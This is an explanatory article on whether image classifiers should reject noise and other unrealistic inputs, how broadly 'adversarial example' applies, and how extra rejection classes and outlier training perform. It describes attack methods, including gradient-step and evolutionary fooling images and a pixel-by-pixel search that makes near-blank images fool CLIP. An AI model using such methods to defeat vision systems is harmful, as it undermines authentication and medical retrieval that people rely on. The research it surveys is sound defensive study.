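# Should an image classifier detect unrealistic inputs, and which misclassified images count as adversarial examples?

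## What a classifier does with an image that shows nothing

An image classifier is a computer program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "bicycle". Most are neural networks. Developers train them on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting internal numbers called weights until the outputs mostly match the labels. Every training picture shows something on the list. In use, however, a classifier accepts any grid of pixels of the right size, including television static, a child's drawing or a photograph of an object that isn't on the list. An ordinary classifier returns a label for each of these.

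It is an open design question whether a classifier should label such an image or do something else, such as flag it as unrealistic. The question is related to a dispute about adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make a model answer wrongly. Researchers have mostly studied adversarial examples made by slightly altering a photograph that the classifier labels correctly. But an attacker can start with something other than a photograph, and people disagree about how broadly the term should apply. It is not obvious that labeling static "cat" is the same kind of mistake as labeling a dog "cat", or that it is a mistake worth fixing.

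### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 1,024 pixels, and each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so the list has 3,072 entries. Each entry is usually a whole number from 0 to 255. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, called pixel space. Two images that differ slightly in a few values are close together in this space.

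A classifier is a function from such points to scores. In the version that Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, teaches first, the function takes the 3,072 numbers together with the weights and returns ten numbers, one score per class. Raw scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, so designers usually pass them through a formula called softmax:

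$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

Here $o_i$ is the score for class $i$. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results sum to one, so they look like probabilities. The classes keep the same ranking. Scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "truck" become 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier returns the class with the highest percentage as its label, and in this literature "confidence" usually means that percentage.

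Subtracting ten from all three scores gives −8, −9 and −10 but leaves the percentages unchanged, because the common factor cancels. Softmax percentages depend only on the differences between scores, so if low scores for every class were a sign that the image belonged to none of them, the percentages would not show it. Because the percentages must sum to 100%, the top one can never fall below 10% in a ten-class system, whatever the image. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls the underlying premise, that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes, the closed-world assumption.

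Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, give the same point in terms of probability. Write $x$ for the image and $y$ for the label. Most classifiers estimate $p(y|x)$, the probability of a label given the image, and by Bayes' rule

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}.$$

The term $p(x)$, which measures how likely the image is to occur at all, is in the denominator and is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect how the classes compare. Suppose that a certain grid of static has probability 10^-5000 among pictures of cats and 10^-5003 among pictures of dogs, and that the two classes are equally common. The grid is extremely unlikely in either class, but it is a thousand times more likely among cats, so the correct value of $p(\text{cat}|x)$ is 99.9%. A classifier could compute this value perfectly, and its output still would not show that the image is unrealistic.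 Detecting that requires an estimate of $p(x)$ or $p(x|y)$, which calls for a generative model, meaning a model that represents how likely images are or that produces new ones.

Real networks do not compute these probabilities exactly, so their response to noise has to be measured. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91%. The average was 77% both for a network trained on ten classes of small colour photographs and for one trained on a hundred classes, although a network with no evidence for any class should assign a much lower probability to each when there are a hundred.

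Classifiers do not always assign high confidence to noise. When Hechtlinger and colleagues ran 100 noise images through Inception-v4, a network with a thousand classes, the top label was "kite", at about 8% on average. The top five classes together got 19.6%, compared with the 0.5% they would get if the probability were spread evenly. Images with more structure got labels with higher confidence. Seven of eleven Jackson Pollock paintings got a label such as "spider web" or "poncho" with more than 50% confidence. The photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston was labeled "volleyball", at 38%, since boxing was not among the thousand classes.

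Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a network usually assigns lower confidence to noise than to real test pictures. For the ten-class photograph network, a random real picture outscored a random noise image 97% of the time. A high confidence score means little by itself, but comparing scores separates most noise from most photographs. This holds for noise that nobody selected. Experimenters who search for fooling images can find them, and a classifier labels these images with high confidence although people place them in none of the classes.

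One theoretical result suggests that careless training does not fully explain this overconfidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, a common component that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If all of an input's values are multiplied by an ever larger number, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves. The gaps between the scores then grow linearly with the multiplier, and softmax converts them into a confidence that approaches 100%. The proof covers almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights. But it requires inputs that can grow without limit,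 whereas pixel values stop at 255, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

### How much of pixel space is pictures

A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256^3072, or about 10^7398, different images of that size. If each of the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived had looked at three new pictures every waking second for sixty years, they would have seen about 4 × 10^20 pictures in total.

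A program that fills the grid by choosing each value at random will produce coloured static. Ruderman (1994), reviewing the statistics of natural scenes, remarked that images made this way practically never contain a naturalistic scene, or even a tree. In photographs, neighbouring pixels mostly have similar colours and edges continue from one pixel to the next, whereas random filling makes every value independent of the rest. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021) describes a subtler regularity in natural images, which is that variation gets weaker at finer scales, following a power law. In *Generative Models of Images*, a Berkeley lecture, Efros (2025) describes meaningful images as forming a manifold, which can be pictured as a thin curved sheet inside the space of all images. Others call it the data manifold. This is a useful assumption, but realistic images may not lie on anything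 so tidy.

A tiny share of pixel space can still hold a great many images. If each of a photograph's 3,072 values can stay the same, go up one level or go down one level, there are 3^3072 possible images, or about 10^1466, and a person would see the same photograph in every one. Together they fill about one part in 10^5932 of pixel space. An attacker limited to imperceptible changes therefore has enormously many candidates without using any of the static that makes up the rest of the space.

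Nearly every possible input is noise, but that doesn't show how often a classifier will receive noise in use. The photos that cameras take and people upload are not random samples of all possible images. A classifier could confidently label every possible noise image, and its users might never see it happen. Whether they do depends on who or what supplies the images.

### Realistic and clear are different things

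An odd input may not look like a real picture, or it may show nothing that anyone can identify. One problem can occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of bicycles from photographs of birds.

| | People agree on the label | People disagree or decline to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible as a photograph** | A clear photograph of a bicycle | A photograph so blurred that it might show either |
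| **Not plausible as a photograph** | A clear line sketch of a bicycle | Pixel noise |

Whether an image is realistic depends on what kind of images the system expects. The sketch is a good drawing, and it counts as unrealistic here only because the system expects photographs. Noise would be unrealistic for any system, since it would not plausibly arise as a picture of anything. The columns depend on the true label, meaning the label the image ought to get, and in practice the best available way to determine it is to ask people.

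A filter for realism would reject the sketch, although even a child could label it. It would accept the blurred photograph, for which neither answer could fairly be marked wrong. Anyone who wants to limit adversarial examples to sensible images therefore has to decide whether "sensible" means that the image is realistic or that people can tell what it shows. One contest, in which classifiers had to tell birds from bicycles, used agreement among people as its criterion.

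The same distinction appears in work on classifiers that may abstain, or decline to give a label. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates ambiguity rejection, for inputs in a region where the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike anything in the training data. Blurred photographs fall under ambiguity rejection and noise under novelty rejection. The simplest rule is to abstain whenever the top softmax percentage falls below a threshold $t$. Raising $t$ should reduce errors among the remaining answers, but Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) stress in *Classification with Reject Option* that the model then rejects more inputs, including good ones.

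A threshold on softmax also doesn't separate the two reasons for refusing. An even split between "bird" and "bicycle" may mean that both fit or that neither does. Hechtlinger and colleagues find the same problem in methods that return a set containing every label whose $p(y|x)$ clears a threshold. Such a method is most likely to return an empty set when all the classes tie, when it should list them all. They build their sets from $p(x|y)$ instead, so that an image far from every class gets no label and one that fits several classes gets several. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret the sets the same way for two classes, treating an empty set as a novelty rejection and a set of two as an ambiguity rejection.

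Ties between classes are a problem even for a classifier that makes no mistakes. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) describes a hypothetical image on the line between "apple" and "orange". A change too small to see makes the classifier label it "apple" with 51% confidence, and another switches the label back to "orange", although the image does not truly represent either fruit. An attacker who caused such a switch would have revealed very little wrong with the classifier.

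### The close-up of the sun

In November 2019, users of the forum LessWrong had a short exchange about what should count as an adversarial example. In *The Goodhart Game*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that the subject was overrated, because any classifier that makes errors can in principle be attacked. Suppose your model is 99% accurate and an attacker's is 99.9% accurate, with errors uncorrelated with yours. The attacker looks for inputs on which the two models disagree. In about ten out of eleven such cases, the attacker's model is right and the input is an attack on yours.

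The arithmetic is correct. Out of 100,000 images, your model gets 1,000 wrong and the attacker's gets 100 wrong. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on one image, only yours is wrong on 999, and only the attacker's is wrong on 99. With two possible answers, the models disagree on the 1,098 images where only one of them is wrong, and the attacker's is right on 91% of those.

The assumption of uncorrelated errors matters less here than it seems to. If the models never failed on the same image, they would disagree on 1,100 images, and the better model would be right on 1,000 of them, or ten in eleven. If all 100 of the better model's mistakes were also mistakes of yours, they would disagree on 900 images, and the better model would be right on every one. Overlap raises the attacker's hit rate, but its main effect is that the attacker never finds the images both models get wrong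 together.

The argument relies more heavily on the assumption that the inputs have a true label. John_Maxwell has the attacker search "the input space", but the accuracy figures of 99% and 99.9% describe images like those in some test set. A search through all of pixel space would find almost nothing but static. Two models may well disagree about a grid of static, but neither accuracy figure applies there, and if every class is an object, neither model is right.

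A commenter, Gurkenglas, thought the argument would wrongly count some images as adversarial examples. Gurkenglas wrote that a perfect cat detector does better than one that also labels close-ups of the sun as cats, but that those close-ups are not adversarial examples because they are far from any likely starting image. John_Maxwell replied with a broader definition. If an adversary can find a close-up of the sun that a detector calls a cat, he wrote, that image is an adversarial example because someone has deliberately made the classifier misclassify.

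Both usages have precedents. Gurkenglas meant what can be called a perturbation-based adversarial example, which is a correctly labelled image that has been changed by no more than a fixed distance ε and then receives a different label. The broad reading is close to a definition by Ian Goodfellow, one of the researchers who began this line of work. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts that definition, under which an input is an adversarial example if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, regardless of its other properties.

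Gilmer and colleagues explain why the narrow version is convenient. If ε is small, the altered image keeps the original's label, so a computer can check the classifier's answer without asking a person. Nobody has an automatic way to do that for images far from known ones. The researchers who pioneered the method meant it as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues judged that, by 2018, the solutions had not carried over.

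John_Maxwell has the better case about the close-up of the sun. It is a realistic photograph, everyone agrees that it shows no cat, and a cat detector can correctly output "no". A "yes" is wrong however much the image differs from other photographs. Such a case is usually called an unrestricted adversarial example, meaning a misclassified image that has a clear true label and need not be close to any existing image. But the example does not settle how to treat static. A cat detector that outputs "yes" for static is wrong for the same reason. A classifier that can only output one of ten animals has no correct answer for static, so any objection to its answer is an objection to its list of outputs.

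### When a wrong label for nonsense does harm

Whatever we call images that show nothing, someone building a system wants to know whether they matter in practice. Gilmer and colleagues sort what an attacker may submit into five kinds. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to these images.

| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Would static serve? |
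|---|---|---|
| **Indistinguishable perturbation:** a given image with changes nobody can detect | They found no compelling one | No |
| **Content-preserving perturbation:** a given image with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing broadcast that must slip past a copyright filter | No, viewers want the match |
| **Non-suspicious input:** anything that looks real to a person | A disguise to get past a face-recognition camera and guards | No, guards would react |
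| **Content-constrained input:** anything that carries a required content | Spam images that must deliver an advertisement | No, the message would be lost |
| **Unconstrained input:** anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | Yes |

Static helps only the unconstrained attacker. The two rows above that attacker's row match the earlier distinction between realism and clarity. An attacker who must not arouse suspicion needs a realistic picture and may not care whether it is clear. A spammer needs a readable advertisement, however odd it looks.

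A stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition is the clearest reason to worry about meaningless images. The thief is alone with the phone and can show it anything. If the classifier labels some meaningless pattern "owner", the phone opens, even though the pattern does not look like a face. There are practical obstacles, since the thief has to produce something physical and the phone Gilmer and colleagues discuss, the iPhone X, also measures depth. Even so, they note that people had already fooled it. The same flaw is nearly harmless at a face-recognition gate with a guard, because someone holding a sheet of static up to the camera will not get far, whatever the software outputs.

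Researchers disagree about whether it matters how common the bad inputs are. Gilmer and colleagues argue in their main text that a classifier should be easier to attack if it errs over a larger volume of the inputs available to an attacker. Goodfellow, a co-author, argues in a separate section that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases. He thinks security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably and are shared by many models. As an example, he cites a standard attack that calculates a single altered version of each photograph. Most undefended models misclassify these versions, even though they take up no volume.

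How much the rarity of such inputs matters depends largely on what the attacker knows. Suppose one noise pattern in a million unlocks a phone that allows five tries. A thief guessing blindly has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting in, and halving the volume of bad patterns halves the risk. A thief with white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's weights and training data, can calculate an input that works on the first try, so it makes little difference whether such inputs are one in a million or one in 10^1000. Under black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the labels, the risk depends heavily on how many queries the system permits.

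Human observers are less of a safeguard than the example of the guard at the gate suggests. Gilmer and colleagues discuss experiments in which voice-controlled devices obeyed sounds that listeners could not understand, the audio equivalent of an image of static that opens a lock. A person in the room might hear a short burst of noise and ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues leave open how much more suspicious such noise is than a recording with a command hidden in ordinary speech, and say that it depends on where the device is.

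Nonsense inputs can also occur without an attacker. Hendrickx and colleagues list broken sensors among the ordinary sources of inputs unlike the training data. A scanner with a failing detector may send static to a classifier whose only labels are "healthy" and "diseased". The classifier will return one of the two, and that label will go into the patient's record unless a technician happens to look at the scan.

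## Adding a class for noise and fooling images

If a classifier has no correct label for static, the simplest fix is to add one. A developer with n classes adds class n+1, collects images that belong to none of the original classes, called negatives, and trains the network to put them in the new class. In a common variant, the developer keeps the original n classes and trains the network to spread its confidence evenly across them for negatives, so that a confidence threshold can reject these images.

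Both versions need few extra resources, and in most tests they barely reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. But a developer can collect perhaps a few million negatives, and the network has to generalize from those to all other nonsense images.

### Rejecting random noise

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the traditional "rubbish class" as an extra output with a constant score. In an appendix, they measured how badly classifiers without this class handle noise, counting an error whenever any class got a probability above 50%. A network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits 28 pixels on a side, made errors on 98.35% of 10,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 93.4% and the average confidence on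 errors was 84.4%. A simple model with no hidden layers still failed on 59.8% of the digit noise, so depth was not the cause.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for real image files. Goodfellow and colleagues drew each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while MNIST pixels in their paper run from 0 to 1, so about two-thirds of the noise values fall outside the valid range. They do not mention clipping the values, and without clipping, no valid image could contain this noise.

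One model, a radial-basis-function (RBF) network, made no errors. It compares the input with stored centres and gives a high score only near one of them, so its confidence is low for inputs far from all of them. However, RBF networks generalise poorly. The one that Goodfellow and colleagues tested averaged only 60.6% confidence on ordinary test digits, and when they tried to train deeper networks on similar principles, every version that resisted attack had a high error rate even on its own training set.

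They also trained an ordinary network to reject the noise. Its error rate on random noise fell to zero, and it classified clean digits as well as before. But the network still failed when they altered the noise by one gradient step. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value makes a chosen class more probable, and a gradient step moves every pixel slightly in that direction. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute the gradient almost instantly. On a CIFAR-10 network without noise training, a single step turned random noise into a confident example of a chosen class 75.3% of the time on average. The rate was 100% for frogs and 24.7% for airplanes, the hardest class. An attacker who fails can draw new noise and try again.

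So the network had learned to reject the kind of noise it was trained on, but it failed on images a short distance from that noise. An attacker can compute such images, even though random sampling almost never produces them.

### Fooling images as class n+1

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used much more varied negatives, which were fooling images produced by artificial evolution. Their program keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the current best image for any class in which it scores higher. The search uses only the network's scores, so an attacker would not need the weights.

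The researchers represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, the program mutates each pixel separately, and the results look like static. In the indirect encoding, a small network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Changing one part of that network alters the whole image, so the results have symmetry and repeated patterns. They had hoped the indirect encoding would produce recognisable pictures, because users of the website PicBreeder had used it to breed images that look like real objects.

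On MNIST, both encodings produced unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, and the direct encoding did so in fewer than 50 generations. A network trained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the static images had a median confidence of 21.59% across classes, although 45 classes had images above 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. For comparison, the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives a median of 86.7% for real photographs that the network labels correctly.

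Many of the patterned images contain some feature of the predicted class. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" combines the orange of a starfish with the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues explain that evolution only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not a whole object. When they erased some copies of a repeated feature, the network's confidence often dropped a little, which suggests that it was adding up local evidence regardless of the overall arrangement.

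They then tested the obvious remedy by putting the patterned fooling images in class n+1, training a new network on the enlarged dataset, and evolving new images to fool it.

On MNIST this gave no lasting protection. They added 6,000 fooling images at first, about as many as each digit has, and 1,000 more in each later round, until they had fifteen networks, including the original. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence for newly evolved images fluctuated, with a low of 72.52% for the fourth network, and was 99.15% for the fifteenth. Accuracy on real digits hardly changed.

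The same remedy seemed to work on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, because smaller numbers had not helped. Median confidence on fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. They suspect that patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

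A further test supports this explanation and also shows a drawback of the new class. The retrained ImageNet network put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures in the fooling class, although nobody had bred them to fool a classifier. It had learned to detect a style of computer drawing. The new class therefore collected pictures that do not look like photographs, including many that were clear enough for people to label. A developer who wanted to reject only meaningless images would count those 45 as mistakes.

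The fall to 11.7% is also weaker evidence of security than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the ImageNet network only once, and the attack they report against it used the same patterned encoding as the negatives. Another of their methods, following the gradient from a nearly blank image, had produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence on the original network, but they don't report using it on the retrained one. The median also doesn't show how vulnerable the easiest classes to fool are, which matters because a thief trying to unlock a phone needs only one image that works.

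### Why confidence grows far from the data

The theorem of Hein and colleagues suggests that overconfidence on nonsense inputs comes partly from the structure of ReLU networks, not only from their training sets, so better negative examples might not remove it entirely.

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, the score for class $k$ is $f_k(z) = v_k \cdot z + a_k$, where the vector $v_k$ and the number $a_k$ depend on the region. For an input $x$, the point $\alpha x$ moves outward along a straight line as $\alpha$ grows. The regions are convex, so the point can't return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

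In that last region, let $k$ be the class for which $v_k \cdot x$ is largest. The softmax confidence for class $k$ is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-\alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x \;+\; a_l - a_k}}.$$

Every $(v_k - v_l)\cdot x$ is positive, barring exact ties, so each term in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the confidence approaches 100%. Suppose there are two classes, the difference $(v_k - v_l)\cdot x$ is 0.5, and the constants favour the other class by 3. The confidence for class $k$ rises from about 8% at $\alpha = 1$ to 88% at 10 and 99.9% at 20, even though the image has not become more like class $k$. But in an RBF network, every score shrinks towards zero with distance from the stored centres, so the confidence approaches an even split.

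Hein and colleagues conclude that a threshold on confidence cannot catch these inputs. An extra class still might, because their theorem guarantees only that some class receives high confidence far from the data, and that class could be the rubbish class. A rubbish class with a constant score will not have the highest score in any direction in which a real class's score keeps rising. A learned score can rise too, and the theorem allows it to be the highest in every direction, but ordinary training does not ensure that it will be.

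Hein and colleagues tested how much the limit on pixel values matters by multiplying uniform random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median multiplier was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10, so most of the results were no longer valid images. After the values were clipped back into the permitted range, networks with ordinary training still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images, depending on the dataset.

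The clipped images are valid, but they no longer resemble the original noise. At a multiplier of 8.1, every value above about 0.12 becomes the maximum, so roughly 88% of the values are fully bright and the image is mostly white with coloured specks. The theorem does not explain why networks are confident about these images, because the images lie at a limited distance from the data. Still, scaling followed by clipping is an easy way to find fooling images and requires no gradient.

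### The coverage problem

A developer who wants to reject all nonsense images has to influence the network's output over nearly all of pixel space with a limited number of examples. An attacker can then search the regions those examples missed. An experiment by Hein and colleagues shows both problems.

They trained networks on real images and noise. They made half the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by choosing pixel values at random, then blurred it all to give it some large-scale structure. One version trained the network to give equal confidence to every class on each noise image. Another first searched near each noise image, changing each value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, for the image that got the highest confidence, and trained the network to give equal confidence to every class there. The table gives the average top confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks,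 which can't be lower than 10%.

| Input | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on noise with a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| New noise images | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Photographs from a hundred other classes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Test photographs altered to cause errors | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

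Training on plain noise worked perfectly on new noise but failed almost completely against a search for fooling images near that noise. (MNIST was an exception, with an average of 10.2% even after the search.) Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same weakness four years earlier with a single gradient step. Adding the search to the training fixed this weakness, even against an attack with five times as many steps as the training used. Neither version helped with photographs of objects outside the ten classes.

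The searching version worked by generalising from the negatives, just as the network generalises from thousands of cat pictures to new ones. Its searches covered almost none of the space. A neighbourhood that allows each value to move by 0.3 spans at most 0.6 of the range in each of 3,072 dimensions, so it fills at most 0.6^3072 of pixel space, or less than one part in 10^681. A billion such neighbourhoods would fill less than one part in 10^672. New noise images almost certainly fall outside all of them, yet the network still gave those images 10% confidence.

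The size of pixel space therefore does not by itself make a rubbish class unworkable. If it did, the same argument would show that no network can learn to recognise cats. The obstacle is that training on samples controls the results on similar samples, while an attacker can search for exceptions. After training with the search, the network for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, had an average confidence of 10.1% on altered noise, about as low as it can go. But when Hein and colleagues gave it noise that they had scaled up and clipped, it had more than 95% confidence on 50.2% of the images. For networks trained the same way on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the figures were 3.4% and zero.

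### Choosing better negatives

Defenders of the extra class can reply that negative examples do not have to cover pixel space. The examples might only need to surround the real images closely, so that any path from one class to another passes through the rubbish class. Or they might teach the classifier features that separate real images from everything else.

Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces*, tested the idea of surrounding the data, starting with three-pixel images in two classes, rising and falling brightness. An ordinary network divided the whole cube of possible images between the two classes. When Roos replaced half the training images with random noise labelled "null", the two classes shrank to small regions around their true examples. The training used about 15,000 noise images, as many as a grid with 25 points along each side of the cube. Filling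 MNIST's 784 dimensions as densely would take 25^784 images, or about 10^1096. On MNIST, random noise alone helped very little.

Two other kinds of negative helped much more: averages of two different digits, and digits cut into square tiles and shuffled. Roos explains the effect geometrically. Pixels in MNIST are almost all black or white, so the digits lie near the corners of a 784-dimensional cube. Averages of two digits lie between corners, as do slightly altered digits. Shuffled digits lie near other corners, which heavily altered digits approach. Networks trained on both kinds of negative made almost no wrong classifications at any attack strength, and their accuracy on clean digits stayed near 99%.

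However, the null-trained networks sent nearly all altered digits to the null class once the change per pixel exceeded 0.1, including many that people can read easily. That is a success if the user only needs to avoid a wrong label, but not if the user needs a label. A more serious limitation is that Roos computed every attack on an ordinary network, in a single gradient step, and then tested the null-trained networks on the results. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, would target the null-trained network itself. Roos lists stronger attacks and photographs as topics for further research.

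A shell of negative examples around the pictures of cats also leaves a gap in principle. It limits the "cat" region that contains those pictures, but the network could still have a second "cat" region beyond the shell. This may matter little when an attacker has to start from a real photograph and change it slightly, but the phone thief can start from any image.

The best evidence for teaching general features comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. As negatives, they used real pictures scraped from the web that were unrelated to the task, and they trained classifiers to spread their confidence evenly across all classes when shown one. They tested the classifiers on other kinds of outliers, such as textures, scenes and several types of noise. With the threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, the training reduced the share of ordinary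 pictures that a CIFAR-10 classifier wrongly rejected from 34.9% to 9.5%. A classifier for house numbers became better at rejecting emojis, although its negatives were natural photographs.

The choice of negatives made a large difference. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted by noise, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Images made by a trained generator also helped less than real ones. The variety of the negatives mattered more than their number. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, negatives from ten other classes gave an average detection score of 78.5%, thirty gave 85.1%, and fifty gave only 85.3%. Cutting the web collection to 50,000 images made almost no difference. The negatives closest to the real data were not always the best. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved results on the hardest cases but made the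 detector slightly worse at catching noise.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a separate reject class and found it less effective than spreading confidence over the existing classes. Their results for both methods concern outliers drawn from fixed collections, and show that a network can learn to reject many kinds of image absent from its training data. A hospital with a faulty scanner needs that ability, but the results don't show how well the network would resist someone searching for an image it accepts.

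Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, added a class of random noise to CIFAR-10 to see whether it would improve accuracy on real photographs. With uniform noise, accuracy rose in eleven of twelve comparisons, by between 0.2 and 4.7 percentage points, and the networks misclassified at most about five in 10,000 real photographs as noise. More noise brought little further gain, and accuracy fell when they used plain single-colour images or mixed several kinds of Gaussian noise. Their test set contained no noise, so the experiment does not measure how well the networks recognise it.

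### Noise and near-blank images in current models

Many image systems now have no fixed list of classes. Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words, so they can describe an image as noise without needing a class for it. In tests from the past two years, some models did this and others did not, and the result depended heavily on the question. Images optimised for the purpose still fool widely used vision models.

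*Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models (2024)* tested two models, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-OWL2, on random noise, with questions whose right answer was "no". The models did well when asked only whether an object was present, but their performance dropped by an average of 59 to 60% on questions about the object's surroundings or hypothetical changes to the scene.

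Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, showed models patches of a single flat colour, which contain nothing to recognise, and asked them to classify each patch as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. "Other" is in effect class n+1, and two of the three wordings described it as "none of the above". The table shows how often three small open models answered "human" for a flat patch.

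| Model | Category names only | Categories described as kinds of face | Question also mentions a possible face-like pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 of the flat patches, it described a person in every one. The same model had never answered "human" when given only the category names. A "none of these" label was available throughout, so having the option was not enough.

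Part of the trouble may be that these models rely more on language habits than on the picture. *Mirage Probes (2026)* credits Tong and colleagues with the term "mirage" for confident answers to questions about an image when there is no image. In *Seeing without Looking (2026)*, deleting three-quarters of the units that carry image information lowered two models' accuracy at detecting objects by only about 3%. That result is harder to interpret, because the remaining quarter may be enough to recognise many objects.

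The wording of the extra class also matters for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the caption that matches it best. With "none of the above" as the caption for "other", the larger of two CLIP models classified 86.8% of flat patches as human. When Chen and colleagues gave each category several captions, with concrete ones for "other" such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face", the figure fell to zero. The original caption gave CLIP little to match because it didn't describe what nonsense images look like.

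Images like those in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) would be a harder test of that remedy. The search began with a white square and a target caption, such as "a photo of a" followed by an ImageNet class. It repeatedly proposed a random change to one colour value of one pixel and kept the change if it improved CLIP's match with the caption. After 50,000 proposals, about 440 of the 150,528 values had changed, and the image still looked almost blank. CLIP then ranked the target caption first for 94.1% of the thousand classes. Making the same number of random changes without the search left results near chance. The method also succeeded for 85.8% of classes on DINOv3, a recent model that learns from images without text.

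Such images can do harm even when no one mistakes them for real pictures. In a medical example, near-blank images matched written radiology reports better than the patients' own X-rays did. When a search system passed the top-ranked near-blank image to a vision-language model, the model could not complete its task because it had not received the real X-ray. However, these images tend to work only on the model they were made for, and transforming them can weaken their effect.

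Gupta and colleagues attacked published models without adding a class for nonsense images, so they did not test whether one would help. Their scores suggest that adding a caption for nonsense would not be enough by itself. The near-blank images matched their target captions with an average score of 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the same classes. A model would choose the nonsense caption only if that caption matched the near-blank image better than the right caption usually matches a real photograph.

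## Classifiers that also say whether an image is real or generated

A developer who adds a class for nonsense needs negative examples, and the choice of examples largely determines what the class will catch. A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces negative examples as part of its training. It consists of two neural networks, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to estimate whether an image is real or generated. Several research groups have trained the discriminator to predict ordinary labels as well, so that one network both classifies an image and estimates its origin.

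When this work began, most generated photographs looked unrealistic, so a network that detected generated images was mostly detecting unrealistic ones. Generators have since improved so much that a network's real-or-generated output may now reject images that people find plausible.

### The game between the two networks

The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$ and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and returns a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The two networks compete over a single quantity:

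$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

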